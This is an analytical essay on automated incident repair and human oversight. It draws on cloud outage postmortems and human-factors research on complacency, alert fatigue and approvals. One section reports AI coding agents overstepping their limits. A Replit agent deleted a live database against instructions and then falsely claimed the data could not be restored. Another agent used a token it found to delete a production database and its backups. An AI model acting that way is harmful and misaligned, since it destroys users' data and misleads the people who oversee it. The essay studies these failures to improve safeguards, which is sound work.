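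By then the East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such writes. The West Coast databases were now accepting writes that the East Coast lacked, so neither side could take over without losing data. Most of GitHub's applications still ran in the east, and they couldn't work properly when their database calls had to cross the country.

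GitHub's alerts began at 22:54. By 23:02 engineers had found that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement, and at 23:07 they blocked software changes. They called in more database engineers at 23:13. They chose to protect the data even if recovery took longer, which meant restoring terabytes from backups. All the database primaries were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning, and service was fully normal at 23:03, 24 hours and 11 minutes after the incident began. The databases lost no user data, though GitHub still had to reconcile some writes by hand.

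Orchestrator had behaved as its configuration allowed. GitHub changed the configuration so that Orchestrator could no longer move a primary database between regions, and began investing in fault injection to find such problems earlier.

With hindsight, it would have been worth waiting a minute before the failover. Suppose a cross-country failover always leads to 1,451 minutes of degraded service, as this one did, and waiting adds one minute. Waiting is then better if the connection has more than a 1-in-1,451 chance of returning within that minute. But GitHub had never had an internal network failure of this size, and nobody knew beforehand how long the failover would degrade service.

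### Microsoft, February 2012: a date bug diagnosed as broken hardware

When a virtual machine started in Microsoft's cloud, a program inside it created a security certificate valid for one year, calculating the expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which doesn't exist, so the program stopped. According to Microsoft, software on the host server waited 25 minutes for a signal, restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures on a virtual machine that had run no customer code, it classified the server's hardware as faulty.

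The cluster's controller then marked the server "Human Investigate" and recreated its virtual machines on other servers. This rule for moving work off broken machines spread the fault, because each recreated virtual machine needed a new certificate, which triggered the bug again and led the controller to mark the next server too.

The spread stopped because the controller turned off automatic healing and updates when the number of servers awaiting investigation in a cluster of about 1,000 reached a threshold. Some clusters reached the threshold at 5:15 PM Pacific time, 75 minutes after the bug first appeared. Developers identified the bug at 6:38, and at 6:55 Microsoft prevented customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which it had never done before.

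The number of failing servers was better evidence of the cause than anything on a single server. If each server has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a hardware fault in any 75 minutes, a cluster of 1,000 would have five or more independent faults in only about one such period in 13 million. A controller that made this comparison would assign a much higher probability to a shared cause than to five independent faults.

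People then caused a second outage. Seven clusters had been partway through an update, and engineers prepared a package that returned them to older software but included a networking component that worked only with the newer version. They tested the package on one server but did not check whether its virtual machines could reach the network. At 2:47 AM, they skipped the usual gradual rollout and installed it on every server at once, which disconnected every virtual machine in the seven clusters, including those that had been healthy. Most of the clusters were working again by 8:00. Microsoft promised better tests for date errors, faster detection and a way to distinguish this kind of software failure from broken hardware.

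### AWS, April 2011: a shortage of space for copies

AWS's storage service keeps several copies of each customer's virtual disk. If a storage server loses contact with the server holding another copy, it treats that server as failed and searches for space to make a new copy. This normally takes milliseconds. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), a mistaken network change at 12:47 AM on 21 April cut off many storage servers at once. After engineers reversed the change, all these servers began searching for space at the same time. They quickly used up the free space and kept searching, which left about 13 percent of the disks in that part of the region unusable.

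The searches also exposed a rare bug that crashed more servers, whose disks then needed new copies. At 11:30 AM engineers found a way to block the useless searches without blocking other communication. This block later made it harder to add new storage, which staff had to move physically from elsewhere in the region. The recovery lasted until 24 April, and AWS never restored 0.07 percent of the disks to a consistent state. It added spare capacity and changed the software to search less often and to try reconnecting with the old copies first.

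### How quickly people stepped in

These reports provide some direct evidence on human response times. The figures below run from the start of each problem.

| Automated action | Engineers or monitors find the problem | The damage stops or someone reverses the action |
|---|---|---|
| AWS 2025, DNS plan deleted | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| AWS 2025, healthy capacity removed | 1 hour 22 minutes | 4 hours 6 minutes |
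| GitHub 2018, databases moved west | 10 minutes | 12 hours 20 minutes |
| Microsoft 2012, servers wrongly condemned | 2 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes, by automatic threshold |
| AWS 2011, endless search for space | Not published | 10 hours 43 minutes |

At GitHub, the problem was diagnosed quickly, but recovery was slow. A better alert could therefore have saved minutes at most, while a rule against the failover would have prevented nearly all of the disruption. At Microsoft, the automatic threshold was triggered 83 minutes before anyone knew the cause. Five episodes from three companies are too few to establish a typical response time, but they show that a repair program can finish long before a person understands what it has done.

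### What a learner would have recorded

If a learning system had made these decisions and trained on the results, its first estimates of how well they worked would often have been too high.

| Action | Early signal | Later or distant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an old DNS plan | The deletion succeeds | Services throughout the region lose DynamoDB at once |
| Remove a server that fails a check | The server passes the next check | Users get errors if the remaining servers are overloaded |
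| Move the databases west | The new primaries accept writes | Applications are slow, and the two coasts hold different data |
| Recreate a virtual machine elsewhere | The suspect server is out of use | The new host fails up to 75 minutes later |
| Look for space for a new copy | The search finds none | Other searches fail, and more servers crash |

A 60-second check like the one in the Train Ticket experiments could have marked the GitHub failover as a success if it tested only the databases. Measuring page loads would have quickly revealed the slow service, but not the missing writes. The DNS failure was immediately detectable, but the learner would still have had to identify which of several programs caused it. If the learner's state omitted the age of each plan, it could not have told the harmful deletion from thousands of harmless ones.

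Whether one extreme case changes the policy depends on how the learner groups its experience. If 999 of 1,000 failovers each save 30 minutes and one loses 1,451, the average saving is still 28.5 minutes, so a learner that treats them all alike will keep failing over. But suppose the learner also records whether a failover crosses the country, and only five did, including the bad one. Those five lose an average of 266 minutes, so the learner would stop making cross-country failovers. A single event would have changed its policy, and it might then avoid these failovers even when an entire data centre had burned down.

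After one outage, GitHub's engineers understood that cross-country delays would break their applications in the next failover too. A system that learns only from outcomes can't draw that inference from one case, which is a good reason to let engineers add hard rules after an outage.

### Agents with permission to delete

Recent incidents with AI coding agents are harder to reconstruct because the accounts come from unhappy customers, unnamed employees or the companies involved. Language model developers use reinforcement learning in training, but none of these accounts describes an agent that had learned from the results of repairs on the system it damaged.

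In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on his posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent then told him that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

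The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why it issued the command, since a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. The false claim about recovery matters more for automated repair. If an on-call engineer had believed it, they might have given up on recoverable data.

The parties disagree more about an AWS incident in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Amazon's Kiro tool make changes, that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as its operator, and no second person had to approve the change. Some employees also described another outage involving a different Amazon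 tool.

Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief, drew no customer inquiries and affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one region. It also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon's statement that the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

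Both accounts could be largely true, because excessive permissions allowed the tool to delete the environment but it still chose to do so. Amazon's statement doesn't address that choice or give the outage's duration. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests it considered one person's approval too weak a check. Engadget also reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent of employees to use the tool every week, a target that could encourage people to trust it before they know its limits.

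A case from April 2026 comes closer to a failed repair. *'No warning, no confirmation'*, in The Indian Express, reports the founder's account of how an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token elsewhere in the system, and deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, later published the command. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* shows that it was a single request to delete a storage volume. Railway delayed such deletions for 48 hours when they were made through its website, but requests sent by software took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back and that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software requests. No on-call engineer could have stopped the deletion in nine seconds, but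 a delay protects the data even if nobody is watching.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, that agents investigate every alert, repair what they can and page a person only for something truly new. Hochstein replies that agents are extremely complex software, perhaps the most complex that people have built. They would therefore add a new source of failures to the systems they repair.

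Tane's proposal would also create the situation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the hardest tasks, which the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators also get less practice, because the machine handles the routine cases through which they would acquire and keep their skills.

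An operator who takes over also starts without knowing what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching the machine continuously doesn't solve this, because people can't stay effectively attentive for much more than half an hour when little happens. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

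The outage reports support the first half of this argument, because people received problems that were new to them. AWS had no procedure for the collapse of its lease system, Microsoft had never before disabled management everywhere, and GitHub had never rebuilt a whole database cluster from backup. But the reports don't show that automation had weakened anyone's skills. GitHub tested its restore procedure every day, and Microsoft's second outage came from haste and an incomplete test, mistakes that well-practised engineers can also make.

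### Complacency, alert fatigue and approvals

Experiments provide better evidence on attention. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a cursor and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 33 percent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults. An engineer who does other work while a steady, usually successful agent makes repairs is in much the same position as the volunteers whose system had constant reliability. However, this was a laboratory task, and an engineer can also rely on alarms that don't depend on the agent.

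Much of the measured evidence on *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore alerts when there are too many, comes from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one during a patient's visit. If that rate held, three more reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The figure may not transfer to on-call work, because a vaccination reminder is easier to ignore than a page about a database outage. The study still suggests that an unnecessary escalation makes people less likely to act on the next one, an effect that a budget for calls only partly captures.

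Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Careful and careless reviewers could both approve at that rate. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who rejects 7 percent of requests at random approves about 93 percent of the harmful ones. A reviewer who rejects every harmful request and 6 percent of the harmless ones also approves about 93 percent overall. An operator could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a harmful request that the system will never execute and recording whether the reviewer rejects it.

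In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with long experience. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise code that nobody has deployed yet, but it would not have helped PocketOS.

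Amazon now requires a second approver, which helps only if that person checks the change independently. If each reviewer misses half of all harmful changes, two independent reviewers together miss a quarter, but they still miss half if the second trusts the first.

### What an escalation should contain

An engineer who takes over from software needs to see the evidence and know what actions were tried, what the current risk is and how much time is left. We can reconstruct roughly what GitHub's engineers could have used when the alerts began.

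| Part of the message | GitHub at 22:54 UTC |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The East Coast link failed for 43 seconds and is back. The primary databases are now in the west. Each coast has writes that the other lacks. |
| Actions tried | Automatic failover. No attempt to move back. |
| Current risk | Applications in the east are slow or failing. Moving back now would lose data. |
| Time left | Every minute adds western writes that someone must reconcile before a return. |

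The engineers discovered the new arrangement eight minutes later by querying Orchestrator, and another 11 minutes passed before they called in more database engineers. By the time those engineers were investigating, the west had been taking writes for nearly 40 minutes, and GitHub felt it could no longer go back. An earlier message might have left GitHub more options.

Evidence should include observations as well as a diagnosis. The diagnosis "hardware fault" would have misled an engineer at Microsoft in 2012, while the observation "Three new virtual machines failed to report, and so did those on 40 other servers" (an invented count) would have pointed towards the software. A claim that data is beyond recovery needs a source, such as the result of an attempted restore, as the case of Replit's agent shows.

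The list of actions must include anything unfinished or still running. GitHub's engineers blocked other software changes before planning a repair because they needed the system to stop changing. Servers in Microsoft's seven clusters had different combinations of old and new software, and a repair that suited one combination could break another.

The time left is the hardest part to estimate. At 06:51 GitHub predicted recovery in two hours, assuming that its database copies would catch up at a steady rate. They slowed down as users in Europe and America started work, and were not in sync until 16:24, nine and a half hours after the prediction. A range, given with its main assumption, would have been more useful than one figure. Some deadlines are easy to miss. GitHub had paused webhooks, the automatic messages that tell other companies' software about changes. About 200,000 of them expired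 in the queue because nobody had noticed their time limit. The message should also state what the software will do if nobody answers.

Escalation helps only if the message reaches someone. Microsoft's *Details of the December 28th, 2012 Windows Azure Storage Disruption* describes storage servers that had returned from repair without a protective setting. The monitoring that should have caught this was also defective, so it neither raised an alarm nor escalated the problem. Escalation should also avoid depending on systems that are likely to fail. In 2025, AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before the rest of the recovery could proceed. GitHub's public explanation was late because its blog was published through a page-building service that its engineers had paused to protect the data.
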